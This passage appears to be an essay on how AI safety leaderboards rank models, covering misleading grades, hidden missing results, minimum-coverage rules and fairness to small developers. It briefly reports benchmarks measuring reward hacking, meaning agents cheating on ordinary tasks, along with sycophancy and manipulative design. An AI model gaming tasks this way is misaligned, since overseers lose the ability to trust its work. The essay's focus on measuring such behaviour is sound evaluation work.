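Single ranks can lead readers to see differences that the data can't support. Tiers can fix this, but only if the evaluator draws the lines where the evidence separates models. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives letter grades to 17 models in a table that it labels preliminary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A with 81 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gets a B with 79, the same grade as Grok 4.1 Fast with 66. The grades make Opus look closer to Grok than to Sonnet, although it is two points behind Sonnet and 13 ahead of Grok.

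A ranking is better when models the evaluator can't separate share a position, with each model's score and interval printed beside it. Gray Swan's fourth to eighth places could all read "4–8". FAR.AI's list could have Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first, followed by Gemini and Grok. This looks less decisive, but a buyer who sees a tie can choose on price or another test without thinking they have sacrificed safety.

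Blank cells make a table ugly, and publishers can hide missing results without meaning to. The chart in Artificial Analysis' launch article shows 26 of 56 models. A line chart in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* covers only each month's top ten, and a gap means that the provider "did not place". F5 helpfully explains the gap, but a provider that scored poorly would look the same on the chart as one that nobody tested.

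Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, but many models lack results on some benchmarks. It has results for 54 models on each of two misuse benchmarks and for 20 on reward hacking, which means cheating by an agent on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. The summary cards for both show chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking. The card for Gemini 4 Hydrogen shows reward hacking, sycophancy and manipulative design instead, so it doesn't show whether the model has results on chemical or biological misuse. The card would be clearer if it listed both and labeled any missing result "not tested".

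When a ranking hides missing results, reports about it can overstate what it shows. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from those two companies. That is true of the 20 models with results, but the tracker includes 58 others without them. Similarly, AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* called Claude Opus 4.5 "the safest frontier model" based on its average over six tests. "Best average among the models tested" would have been accurate, and evaluators can make such wording more likely by including the number of models in the table's title.

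Unlike the older board, the tracker has a public changelog, a policy on independence and a way to report errors, and Gray Swan says it publishes every result. A changelog is especially useful for checking gaps because it lets readers see when a row appeared or disappeared.

### Minimum coverage

A ranking needs a minimum number of results for entry, or a model with a single result on an easy benchmark could come first. If the minimum is a percentage, such as results on at least eight of ten benchmarks, developers can still withhold their two worst results.

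A percentage also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If n models each have results on a share f of B benchmarks, the number that all of them share is at least:

B × [1 − n × (1 − f)]

If a ranking covers ten benchmarks and requires each model to have results on at least 80% of them, any two models share at least six benchmarks and any three share at least four. Five models may share none, because each could lack a different pair, so a ranking of five or more models may have no benchmark on which to compare them all.

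Requiring every ranked model to complete the same core benchmarks avoids both problems. The evaluator should also set a minimum quality standard for each result, preferably by limiting the width of its interval. If Gray Swan had required 20,000 chats per model, it would have excluded o3, even though o3 had enough data to distinguish it from Claude. A maximum width of one percentage point would have kept o3 in. Neither rule would have caught the timing problem, which requires a separate rule, such as testing every model over the same dates.

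### The objection from small developers

Strict entry rules tend to keep new and small developers' models out of a ranking. A large company can offer evaluators free credits and early access, so its models may have complete results within days of release, while a startup's model may go untested for months. If buyers see only ranked models, the startup loses customers, and evaluators then have even less reason to test its model. ISED similarly warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting standards may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

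Under FAR.AI's rule, a small developer can't get into a ranking of four leading providers by scoring well or by paying for its own tests.

This argument is a good reason to include incomplete models on the page, but it does little to justify giving them a rank. If an evaluator lists them separately with their possible ranks, buyers can still find them and see that results are missing because the models weren't fully tested.

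The evaluator can also pay for the core tests itself. At HAL's average of $1.84 per run, a core of 100 tasks would cost $184 per model, which is affordable even for a long list of small developers. The evaluator can test models in order of release, or in random order when several arrive together, so that the best-connected companies don't always go first.

Lowering the minimum number of usable runs for small developers would be a mistake. A broken agent can look very safe, so ranking one on only a handful of usable runs could put it above models that worked properly. The evaluator should offer help with the setup and, if the runs still fail, list the model without a rank and publish the failures.

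Large developers can exploit strict rules too. A company that expects to come last could drop out of the ranking by refusing access to one core test. The main page should therefore still list its model, marked "unranked: developer refused access", along with its other results.
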